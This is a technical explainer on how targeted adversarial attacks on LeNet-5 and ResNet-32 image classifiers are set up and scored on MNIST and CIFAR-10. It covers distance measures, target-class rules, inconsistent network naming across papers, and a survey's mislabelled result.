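# Targeted adversarial attacks on LeNet-5 and ResNet-32: how they are set up on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and how success is judged

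## Targeted attacks, the two datasets and the terms used to measure change

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, while a person still recognises what it shows. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand. If the target for a handwritten 3 is 7, for example, a result of 8 counts as a failure. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Many papers test targeted attacks on two small neural networks, LeNet-5 for handwritten digits and ResNet-32 for small colour photographs, and report the share of attempts that succeed. That share also depends on choices besides the attack itself, such as which images and target classes the researchers try, how large a change they allow and what they count as a success.

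The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the problem back to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to search for adversarial inputs. Szegedy's group worked on deep networks, coined the term "adversarial example" and posed the targeted problem of finding the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen class. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes an open-source attack library, includes an example adapted from Biggio's group. A linear classifier learns to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack then changes a 3 step by step until the classifier labels it a 7. The targeted and untargeted problems are the same here because there is only one wrong class, but they differ when there are three or more classes.

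### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 9, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that they shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the frame. At least about half the pixels are therefore blank background with a stored value of 0, which an attack can only raise. The first 5,000 test digits come from a collection written by Census Bureau employees, and the last 5,000 from one written by high-school students. The first half is cleaner and easier to read, so an attack tested only on the first thousand test images has not been tested on a typical sample.

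CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 10,000 of them form the test set, with 1,000 from each class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

Ten classes are few enough to test an attack on every possible target. Each image has nine possible target classes, so a full test set allows 90,000 targeted attempts. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked every wrong class on both datasets, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 target classes to save time.

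Researchers still test new attacks on these images. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, used both datasets to test an untargeted attack that only sends images to the network and reads its outputs. It needed an average of 216 queries for MNIST and 341 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1,971 and 3,222 for random search. (They give the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image as 1,024, which is the number of pixels, not values.) *GuidedRay* (2026) tests a new targeted attack on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, with a random target class for each trial.

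### Logits, softmax and the predicted label

Write x for the list of n numbers that make up an image. A network with m classes first computes m raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function then turns them into probabilities F(x), which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. If a network with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so C(x) is the first class.

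Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so C(x) is also the class with the largest logit. To make the network output class t, an attacker has to raise the logit of t above the others or lower the others below it. With ten classes, the highest probability can be just over 0.1.

### The targeted problem

Let y be the true label of x, its source class, and let t be some other class, the target class. A targeted attack looks for an image x′ such that

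C(x′) = t, with t ≠ y,

where x′ is close to x under some stated distance and every pixel value of x′ stays within the range that an image can have. An untargeted attack asks only that C(x′) ≠ y. Any solution to the first problem also solves the second, and the reverse does not hold. As Carlini and Wagner point out, one can solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original.

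*STROKE* (2026) reports results for an attack that covers small parts of the image, in an untargeted version and a version targeted at one chosen class, against the same type of network. On CIFAR-10 both versions always succeeded, but the untargeted one took 56 queries on average and the targeted one 186. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the untargeted attack still always succeeded and took 46 queries, while the targeted one succeeded 80.8% of the time and took 1,551. Targeting a class can therefore take about three times as many queries even when the success rate stays at 100%, and with more classes it can also lower the success rate.

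The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks looks smaller when measured by the size of the change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked them at each size. Forcing a particular class took only modestly more distortion than causing any error, and the extra amount fell as the images grew. If that trend extends down to images as small as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeted attacks should need the most extra distortion on these datasets.

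Carlini and Wagner require the target label t to differ from the true label, whereas *GuidedRay* requires it to differ from the label that the network predicts for the unaltered image. The two rules differ only for images that the network misclassifies. If the network already calls a photograph of a dog a cat, for example, "cat" is a legitimate target under the first rule, and the attack succeeds without changing anything. Carlini and Wagner note that this affects their own measurements, because if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the easiest target class requires no change for the other 20%. The choice of rule matters little when the network is accurate and the changes are small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the same point about the competing definitions of an untargeted adversarial example.

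*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses "target label" to mean the class that a newly generated image is supposed to depict. The attack tries to keep the classifier from recognising that class, so despite the term, it is untargeted in the sense used here. It also has no original image that the generated image must stay close to.

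### Three distances and two pixel scales

Nearly all papers measure closeness with one of three distances:

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ between x and x′.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value.

In an invented example, four pixels change in a grey image whose values run from 0 to 1. Two background pixels rise from 0 to 0.2 and 0.4, and two ink pixels fall from 1 to 0.6 and 0.2. The changes are +0.2, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.8, so the L0 distance is 4, the L2 distance is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.64) = 1.0, and the L-infinity distance is 0.8.

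Very different alterations can have the same L2 distance, as a comparison with two other changes to an MNIST image makes plain.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The four pixels above | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| All 784 pixels change by 1/28 | 784 | 1.0 | 0.036 |

The first row is best for an attack that minimises L0 and the last row is best for one that minimises L-infinity, although the rows are equal by L2. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three distance measures perfectly captures what people perceive.

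L0 is ambiguous for colour images. If an attack changes the red and blue values of one CIFAR-10 pixel, it has altered one pixel but two numbers. Carlini and Wagner count this as one change, except when they compare their attack with others that count differently. The L2 distance grows with the number of values in the image, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also use the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by n. For the four-pixel change on MNIST, this is 1/784, or about 0.0013.

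Both datasets store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. On the stored scale, the four changes above become 51, 102, −102 and −204. The L2 distance is then 255 and the L-infinity distance 204, while L0 is still 4. Papers don't always specify which scale they use. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), give L-infinity limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The 8 only makes sense on the 0-to-255 scale. On the 0-to-1 scale it is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is about a tenth of the MNIST limit. Suwandi and Yin also allowed 0.3 on MNIST, but their limit of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 is more than six times 8/255.

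An L-infinity limit also differs from an L2 limit. If each of an image's n values can change by up to ε, the L2 distance can reach ε√n, which is 8.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

### The smallest change, or a fixed limit

An attacker wants a confident wrong answer and a small change to the input, but these goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, sorts attacks by how they handle this conflict. For targeted attacks, the two versions of the problem are as follows.

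- A minimum-distortion attack minimises the distance between x and x′, subject to C(x′) = t.
- A fixed-limit attack minimises a loss, a number that falls as the network moves towards answering t, subject to the distance being no more than a perturbation limit ε (epsilon).

In both versions x′ must remain a valid image. Szegedy's group posed the problem in the first way, with the L2 distance.

A minimum-distortion attack gives a success rate for every distance limit, while a fixed-limit attack gives one only for the limit used. Suppose a minimum-distortion attack on three images succeeds at L2 distances of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5. Its success rate is one in three at a limit of 1, two in three at a limit of 2, and 100% at a limit of 3. The median distance, 1.4, is the smallest limit at which at least half the attempts succeed. A fixed-limit attack run at ε = 2 gives only the success rate at that limit,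 and has to be run again to get the others. Cinà and colleagues reran fixed-limit attacks to find the smallest limit at which each one worked on each image, and some of these attacks then ranked among the best in the comparison.

A success rate is not very informative if there is no limit on how much an attacker may change an image, because the attacker could replace it with a photograph of the target class. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found two L0 attacks that both succeeded on 100% of images when no limit applied. They also scored how close each attack came to the smallest changes that any tested attack found. One scored 98.4% and the other 66.7%, where 100% is the best possible score. Those runs were untargeted, but the same reasoning applies to targeted attacks. A minimum-distortion attack needs its distances reported with its success rate, and a fixed-limit attack needs its ε, distance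 measure and pixel scale reported.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network completely. NIST includes the training data in that knowledge, while Carlini and Wagner assume access to the architecture and all the parameters. The parameters matter most for computing an attack because they let the attacker calculate the gradient, which is how much each logit would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Few real attackers have that much access, but NIST studies this case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. Carlini and Wagner add that an attacker who can only query a network may train a substitute, attack it, and use the altered images against the original network.

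A black-box attacker sends images to the network and sees only its outputs. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker gets probabilities or logits, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker gets only the final label. "Gray-box" cases fall between white-box and black-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

*STROKE* is score-based, so it can detect a small rise in the target class's score even when the label stays the same. A decision-based attack receives only the label. Almost every small change to a picture of a ship leaves the label at "ship", so the attacker can't tell whether the image has moved any closer to "frog". *GuidedRay*, which is decision-based, therefore starts with at least one image that the network already assigns to the target class and uses it as a reference. Its untargeted variant needs no such image.

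## LeNet-5, ResNet-32 and the other networks called by those names

LeNet-5 and ResNet-32 are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, it can detect an edge or the end of a stroke wherever one appears, and the layer needs few weights. A fully connected layer usually needs many more because it has a separate weight for every pair of input and output.

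The 32 in ResNet-32 is the number of layers, but the 5 in LeNet-5 is a version number (there were also a LeNet-1 and a LeNet-4), and LeNet-5 has seven layers. Attack papers sometimes use either name for networks with a different design. One of these has about a hundred times as many weights as the network it is named after, and includes a defence against adversarial examples.

### LeNet-5

Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues built LeNet-5 to read handwritten characters in *Gradient Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). The network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a border of blank background is added to MNIST's 28 by 28 images. The larger frame lets corners and stroke endings near the edge of a digit fall in the middle of the area that the later filters cover.

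| Layer | Operation | Output | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Convolution, 5×5 filters | 6 maps of 28×28 | 156 |
| S2 | Pooling over 2×2 squares | 6 maps of 14×14 | 12 |
| C3 | Convolution, 5×5 filters | 16 maps of 10×10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | Pooling over 2×2 squares | 16 maps of 5×5 | 32 |
| C5 | Convolution, 5×5 filters | 120 single values | 48,120 |
| F6 | Fully connected | 84 values | 10,164 |
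| Output | Distance to ten stored patterns | 10 values | 840, set by hand |

Each of the six filters in C1 has 25 weights and a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, so the layer has 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. A pooling layer shrinks each map by merging every 2×2 square into one value. LeNet-5 adds the four values, multiplies the sum by a trained coefficient, adds a trained bias and passes the result through an S-shaped function. The coefficient and bias add two parameters per map.

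Six of the filters in C3 take input from three of the six S2 maps, nine from four, and one from all six. Le Cun's group chose this arrangement to limit the number of connections and to push the filters towards learning different features. The trained weights in the table add up to exactly 60,000, and 80% of them are in C5.

The output layer is unlike that of most later classifiers. For each digit i, it compares the 84 values z from F6 with a stored pattern wᵢ:

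dᵢ = Σⱼ (zⱼ − wᵢⱼ)²

For each digit i, the 84 values wᵢⱼ are each +1 or −1 and form a stylised image of that digit on a 7 by 12 grid. The network predicts the digit with the smallest distance dᵢ. The original LeNet-5 therefore has no logits in the usual sense, though an attacker could use the negative distances instead. Modern versions usually end with a fully connected layer that outputs ten logits, followed by a softmax. If such a version also connects every C3 filter to all six input maps and uses pooling without trainable parameters, it has 61,706 parameters.

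After 20 passes through the 60,000 training images, LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the 10,000 test images, a clean accuracy of 99.05%. When Le Cun and colleagues added 540,000 artificially distorted digits to the training set, the error fell to 0.8%, or 82 images, some of which are also ambiguous to people.

The input format affects how one measures an attack. LeCun's group rescaled the pixels so that background became −0.1 and ink became 1.175. This range is 1.275 wide instead of 1, so a perturbation limit of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to about 0.38 on theirs. If the attack may also alter the border around the 28 × 28 MNIST frame, it can change 1,024 pixels instead of 784, and the largest possible L2 distance at an L-infinity limit of 0.3 rises from 8.4 to 9.6.

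### ResNet-32

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He and colleagues set out to fix a problem with deep networks. When they added layers to a plain network, it got worse even on its own training images. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of two convolutional layers computes some function F of its input x, and the skip connection then adds the input back:

output = F(x) + x

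If a block should leave its input unchanged, its two layers only have to learn to output zeros. Networks built from such blocks are called residual networks, or ResNets, because each block learns only the difference between its input and its output.

For CIFAR-10, He et al. used a simple family of these networks. Each has one convolutional layer, then three stages of 2n convolutional layers each, then one fully connected layer, for a total of 6n + 2 layers. ResNet-32 is the network with n = 5. All the filters cover 3×3 pixels. The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes.

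| Part | Layers | Map size | Filters per layer | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 1 | 32×32 | 16 | 432 |
| Stage 1 | 10 | 32×32 | 16 | 23,040 |
| Stage 2 | 10 | 16×16 | 32 | 87,552 |
| Stage 3 | 10 | 8×8 | 64 | 350,208 |
| Fully connected | 1 | – | – | 650 |

ResNet-32 has about 462,000 weights in total, which matches the 0.46 million that He and colleagues report. Its thirty middle layers are grouped in pairs, and a skip connection runs across each pair. Where the number of maps doubles between stages, the skip connection fills the missing maps with zeros, so it adds no weights. Before the last layer, the network averages each of the 64 final maps down to one number.

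ResNet-32 misclassified 7.51% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so its clean accuracy is 92.49%. The error was 8.75% for the 20-layer version and 6.43% for the 110-layer version, while a version with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million weights did worse than ResNet-32, at 7.93%. Kaiming He's group weren't trying to set a record on CIFAR-10 and say they kept the designs simple on purpose. They trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, which helps explain why ResNet-32 is more accurate than some larger networks in attack papers.

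The network also subtracts an average image from its input. This shifts each pixel by a fixed amount, so it does not change the distances between images, unlike the rescaling in LeNet-5.

### The networks in attack papers

Carlini and Wagner copied two networks from earlier work on defensive distillation, a defence they wanted to break, and used neither LeNet-5 nor ResNet-32. Both networks have four convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, two pooling layers that keep the largest value in each 2×2 square, and three fully connected layers. The CIFAR-10 version has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer. If the convolutions add no border to their input, the MNIST network has about 312,000 weights, five times as many as LeNet-5, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 1.15 million, more than twice as many as ResNet-32.

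The MNIST network reached 99.5% accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 network reached only 80%, when the best networks at the time reached 95%. The CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly, so it had largely memorised them. Carlini and Wagner knew this and left out the usual remedies, such as training on altered copies of the images, because they wanted to match the network in the distillation work.

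Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, present AdvGAN, an attack that trains a second network to produce the alterations. They tested it on three MNIST networks, called A, B and C. A and B come from Tramèr and colleagues, and C from Carlini and Wagner. Two papers that attack the same architecture are usually attacking different weights. C, for example, reached 99.1% accuracy in the AdvGAN paper and 99.5% in the original, so it made nearly twice as many errors after a different training run.

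On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN's ResNet-32 appears to match the original network of that name. Xiao and colleagues describe a 32-layer ResNet from a public TensorFlow code collection, and its accuracy of 92.4% is within a tenth of a point of the original's. Training runs vary by more than this difference. When He and colleagues trained their 110-layer network five times, the error had a standard deviation of 0.16 points.

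AdvGAN's other CIFAR-10 target is a much wider ResNet with an accuracy of 95.0%. The network's code comes from a public challenge by MadryLab, the group behind *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon et al., 2019) uses a network from the same challenge, but with weights that MadryLab produced by adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

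The name LeNet-5 is less reliable. Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN*, use it for two MNIST networks, one of them "with dropout", a technique that switches off random units during training. The first has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters of 3×3, while Le Cun's had three with 6, 16 and 120 filters of 5×5. It has at least 340,000 weights, more than five times the original number. It also takes 28×28 images, pools by keeping the largest value and replaces the S-shaped function with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. It shares LeNet-5's general plan of alternating convolution and pooling before the fully connected layers. The second network lacks this alternation because its only pooling layer comes after both convolutional layers.

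Huan, Boerma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration*, trained a generator of untargeted adversarial examples against a LeNet-5 and a ResNet-50. They cite the 1998 paper for LeNet-5, and their network's accuracy of 99.1% is what one would expect from that design. On its own, though, the accuracy is weak evidence that they used that design, because every MNIST network here scores between 98.8% and 99.5%.

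| Paper | Stated name | Dataset | Actual layers | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Le Cun and colleagues | LeNet-5 | MNIST | 3 convolutional (5×5; 6, 16, 120 filters), 2 pooling, 1 fully connected, distance output | 99.05% |
| Carlini and Wagner | None | MNIST | 4 convolutional (3×3; 32, 32, 64, 64), 2 pooling, 3 fully connected | 99.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | A and B | MNIST | Two designs from Tramèr and colleagues | 99.0% and 99.2% |
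| Xiao and colleagues | C | MNIST | Same as Carlini and Wagner's | 99.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | LeNet5 | MNIST | 2 convolutional (3×3; 32, 64), 2 pooling, 2 fully connected | 98.85% |
| Jiang and colleagues | LeNet5 with dropout | MNIST | 2 convolutional (3×3; 32, 32), 1 pooling, 2 fully connected | 99.14% |
| Huan and colleagues | LeNet-5 | MNIST | Cited to the 1998 paper | 99.1% |
| He and colleagues | ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 31 convolutional (3×3; 16, 32, 64), 1 fully connected | 92.49% |
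| Carlini and Wagner | None | CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional (3×3; 64, 64, 128, 128), 2 pooling, 3 fully connected | 80% |
| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 32-layer ResNet in TensorFlow | 92.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34, also "w32-10 wide" | CIFAR-10 | 32-layer layout with ten times the filters | 95.0% |
| Moon and colleagues | w32-10 | CIFAR-10 | Same layout, adversarially trained | Attacked only images it classified correctly |
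| Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 18-layer ResNet; 16-layer network without skip connections | 85% and 84% |
| Huan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | Cited to He and colleagues | 95.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the accuracies range from 80% to 95.3%, so they are a much better guide to which network a paper used. The ResNet-18 and VGG-16 of Jiang and colleagues are clearly undertrained by the standards of the field, since He's ResNet-20 reached 91.25% with only 0.27 million weights.

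### ResNet-32, ResNet-34 and w32-10

He's group also built a 34-layer network, ResNet-34, for the larger photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It has four stages, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters per layer. A single layer with 512 input maps and 512 output maps has 2.4 million weights, about five times as many as the whole of ResNet-32. ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 don't belong to the CIFAR-10 family, because neither 34 nor 18 equals 6n + 2 for any whole number n.

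A network can pass this check without belonging to the family. A depth of 50 fits the rule with n = 8, but the ResNet-50 that He et al. describe is an ImageNet network made of three-layer blocks. Huan et al. probably attacked an adaptation of it, since their network's 95.3% accuracy is higher than that of any ResNet in He et al.'s CIFAR-10 results.

A wide ResNet keeps the layout of the CIFAR-10 ResNets but multiplies the number of filters in each layer. In the name w32-10, 32 is the depth and 10 is the multiplier, so the three stages have 160, 320 and 640 filters per layer instead of 16, 32 and 64. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to its number of filters times the number in the previous layer, so ten times the filters gives roughly a hundred times the weights, or about 46 million in total.

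AdvGAN's wide network goes by two names in the same paragraph, "Wide ResNet-34" and "w32-10 wide", probably because people count layers differently. He's rule counts the 3×3 convolutions and the final fully connected layer, which for n = 5 gives 31 + 1 = 32. Some versions also put a 1×1 convolution into a skip connection wherever the number of maps changes, which in a wide network happens three times, from 16 to 160, then to 320 and then to 640. Counting every convolution but not the fully connected layer gives 31 + 3 = 34. The same method gives the 28 in WideResNet28x10, another common wide network, because 28 = 6 × 4 + 4.

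*Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), a study of computing hardware, uses a modified ResNet-32 with 31 convolutions of 3×3, two of 1×1 and one fully connected layer, for a total of 34 layers with weights. So "34" on a CIFAR-10 network may mean He's ImageNet design or the narrower ResNet-32 with its layers counted differently. The quickest way to tell is to check the number of filters.

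### The survey entry with 48% success

*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) lists two attacks on "ResNet-32" in its table of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack by Bhagoji and colleagues has a success rate of 100%, and the attack by Moon and colleagues has a success rate of 48% with an average of 1,261 queries. The accompanying text describes the second rate as "as low as 48%". Anyone reading the table would conclude that the second attack is about half as effective as the first on the same network.

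The original paper shows that this is wrong. Moon and colleagues report exactly those figures, 48.0% and 1,261 queries, with the same cap of 20,000 queries per image. But they attacked MadryLab's w32-10, which has about a hundred times as many weights as ResNet-32 and, more importantly, had been adversarially trained as a defense. The survey's table mentions neither fact. The label may have come from dropping the first letter and last number of "w32-10". Elsewhere the survey calls a wide network "ResNet-28-10", where only the final 10 indicates that it is wide.

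Moon's group randomly chose 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They compared their attack with two other black-box attacks, NES and Bandits, and with a white-box attack, PGD (projected gradient descent). PGD follows the network's gradient in small steps while staying within the limit.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Average queries |
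| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | Black-box | 29.5% | 2,872 |
| Bandits | Black-box | 38.6% | 1,877 |
| PGD | White-box | 47.2% | 20 |
| Moon and colleagues' attack | Black-box | 48.0% | 1,261 |

The 48% success rate was the highest in the comparison, slightly above that of an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Against Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, the same attack succeeded on 95.9% of images at a limit of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is 7.65 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly stricter than 8. The defence is the obvious main cause of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because ImageNet photographs have many more pixels to alter, which makes them easier to attack.

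*Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) reports a similar result for another defended network, an adversarially trained WideResNet28x10, on which white-box PGD succeeded at most 36% of the time with nearly the same limit. Its PGD took steps half as large as those in Moon's experiment and attacked a different network, so the 36% and the 47.2% don't show which network was harder to fool. Both rates are far below the 100% in the survey's other ResNet-32 entry.

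The survey mislabels at least one more result. Its table of targeted attacks on ImageNet includes the Bandits attack, with 95.4% success and 1,117 queries. The survey's text describes that experiment as untargeted, and Moon and colleagues list the same two figures among untargeted results. The survey's tables are useful for finding papers, but readers need to check the network and the type of attack in the original paper before reusing a number.

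## Choosing the images and the target class

After settling on a network, a researcher still has to decide which images to attack and which wrong class to aim for. Papers choose among the nine wrong classes of an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image in five main ways:

- a random wrong class for each image
- every wrong class in turn, which makes nine attacks per image
- the next class in order, so that a 3 should become a 4 and a 9 should become a 0
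- the most likely wrong class, meaning the one to which the network already gives the highest probability
- the least likely class

Carlini and Wagner use the next class in order as the target for some of their sample pictures, and *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) does the same for a comparison on a dataset with 200 classes. This rule is easy to reproduce because it needs no random draw, but with ten classes it tests only 10 of the 90 possible pairs of source and target class. On CIFAR-10, for example, the target for a cat is always deer, never dog, and the target for a truck is always airplane.

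The two rules based on likelihood depend on the network, so the same photograph can have different targets in two papers. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, measured how the required change grows as the target becomes less likely. To test a way to recover the true label of an altered image, they aimed five attacks at the second, third, fourth and fifth most likely classes, the most likely class being the correct one. The table gives the average L2 distances for these attacks and, for comparison, their untargeted versions.

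| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, 2nd | MNIST, 5th | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, 2nd | CIFAR-10, 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 4.34 | 4.13 | 12.63 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 9.18 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 2.49 | 2.50 | 3.39 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Jacobian-based | 2.96 | 2.71 | 3.50 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
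| HopSkipJump (black-box) | 1.59 | 1.56 | 2.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Aiming at the most likely wrong class is hardly more difficult than causing any misclassification, so a targeted attack that uses this rule is close to an untargeted one. Some of the targeted averages are slightly lower than the untargeted ones, perhaps because they cover different sets of images.

Changing the target from the second to the fifth most likely class increases the distance by 29–40% on MNIST and 52–67% on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks. The exception is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Its distance triples on MNIST and grows more than eightfold on CIFAR-10. An L2 distance of 12.63 on MNIST is equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale, which anyone would notice. The five least likely classes remain untested as targets.

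When an attack is strong and the limit on pixel changes is loose, the rule for choosing the target class can have little effect on the success rate. Cai and colleagues ran a black-box attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack succeeded on all 100 when they targeted the most likely wrong class and on 97 when they targeted the least likely class, even though the network had given the least likely class an average probability of less than two in a hundred million. The average number of queries changed more, rising from 1.02 to 2.20.

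### Best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner report each attack in three ways:

- Average case: choose the target class at random among the wrong classes.
- Best case: attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- Worst case: attack every wrong class and report the one that was hardest to reach.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. An attack succeeds in the best case if any of the nine attempts on an image works, and in the worst case only if all nine do. The easiest and hardest targets are found by running the attacks, whereas the most and least likely classes are known beforehand from the network's output. Papers sometimes blur this distinction. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner describe a best and a worst case but label the columns of their results "Untargeted" and "Least Likely".

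Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, applied the fast gradient sign method to an image of a handwritten 1, with perturbation limits from 0.1 to 0.4. The attack succeeded for target 8 at a limit of 0.1, for 7 at 0.15, and for 2 and 3 at 0.3. It failed for targets 0, 4, 5, 6 and 9 at every limit in the range. This image therefore counts as a success in the best case and a failure in the worst case, and an attack with a random target has a four in nine chance of success.

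Carlini and Wagner ran the same method on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For each attempt, they looked for the smallest limit that worked and recorded a failure only if no limit worked. The distances in the table are averages over the successful attempts.

| Case | MNIST success | MNIST L-infinity distance | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L-infinity distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
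| Best | 100% | 0.22 | 99% | 0.015 |
| Average | 42% | 0.26 | 51% | 0.029 |
| Worst | 0% | – | 1% | 0.34 |

So the same attack on the same MNIST network has a success rate of 100%, 42% or 0%, depending on the case. A reader can't judge the attack's strength from one of these figures without knowing which case it covers.

These three figures don't establish that some digits are much harder targets than others, because taking the best or worst of nine attempts is enough to produce a spread this large. Suppose all nine targets were equally hard and each attempt succeeded independently 42% of the time. At least one attempt would then succeed on 1 − 0.58⁹ = 99.3% of images, and all nine would succeed on 0.42⁹ = 0.04%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, starting from 51%, gives 99.8% and 0.2%.

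When the attack is strong enough, the success rate no longer differs between the three cases. The gradient sign method reached 100% in all of them on both datasets when it took many small steps instead of one large one. Only the distance still differed, rising from 0.14 to 0.19 to 0.26 on MNIST and from 0.0078 to 0.014 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also always succeeded, with average distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 on MNIST and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51 on CIFAR-10.

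Mean distances can be misleading when some attacks fail. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions on MNIST, one succeeded 80% of the time in the best case, 44% in the average case and 18% in the worst. Its mean L2 distance also fell, from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93, which would suggest that harder targets need smaller changes. The distance probably fell because the mean leaves out failures, so for hard targets it covers only the images that were easiest to alter.

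### Easy and hard pairs of digits

Wei's group showed that some target classes are harder to reach than others. Their Jacobian-based attack on an MNIST network used gradients to find the pixels that most favoured the target class, then set those pixels to full ink. It could change at most 15% of the pixels, or about 118.

The attack turned 94.4% of 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of 7s into 9s. Resemblance between digits, which Wei and colleagues suggest plays a role, can't by itself explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. One might even expect 7s to be easier to turn into 9s, since this attack can only add ink and an added stroke can close the loop of a 9.

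The success rate also varied greatly between targets for a single source digit. The attack turned 97.0% of 1s into 8s and 85.6% into 2s, but only 3.0% into 6s and 0.1% (one image out of 1,135) into 0s. Averaged over all source digits, 2 was the easiest target, at 66.0%, and 0 was the hardest, at 0.8%. Averaged over all targets, the success rate ranged from 7.6% for images of a 2 to 53.4% for images of a 1.

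Because all 90 rates are available, we can calculate what this attack would have scored under different rules. The figures below weight each source digit equally.

| Rule for choosing the target | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Easiest target for each source digit | 73.2% |
| Random wrong class, or all nine | 26.4% |
| Previous digit (3 to 2, 0 to 9) | 21.6% |
| Next digit (3 to 4, 9 to 0) | 18.8% |
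| Hardest target for each source digit | 0.9% |

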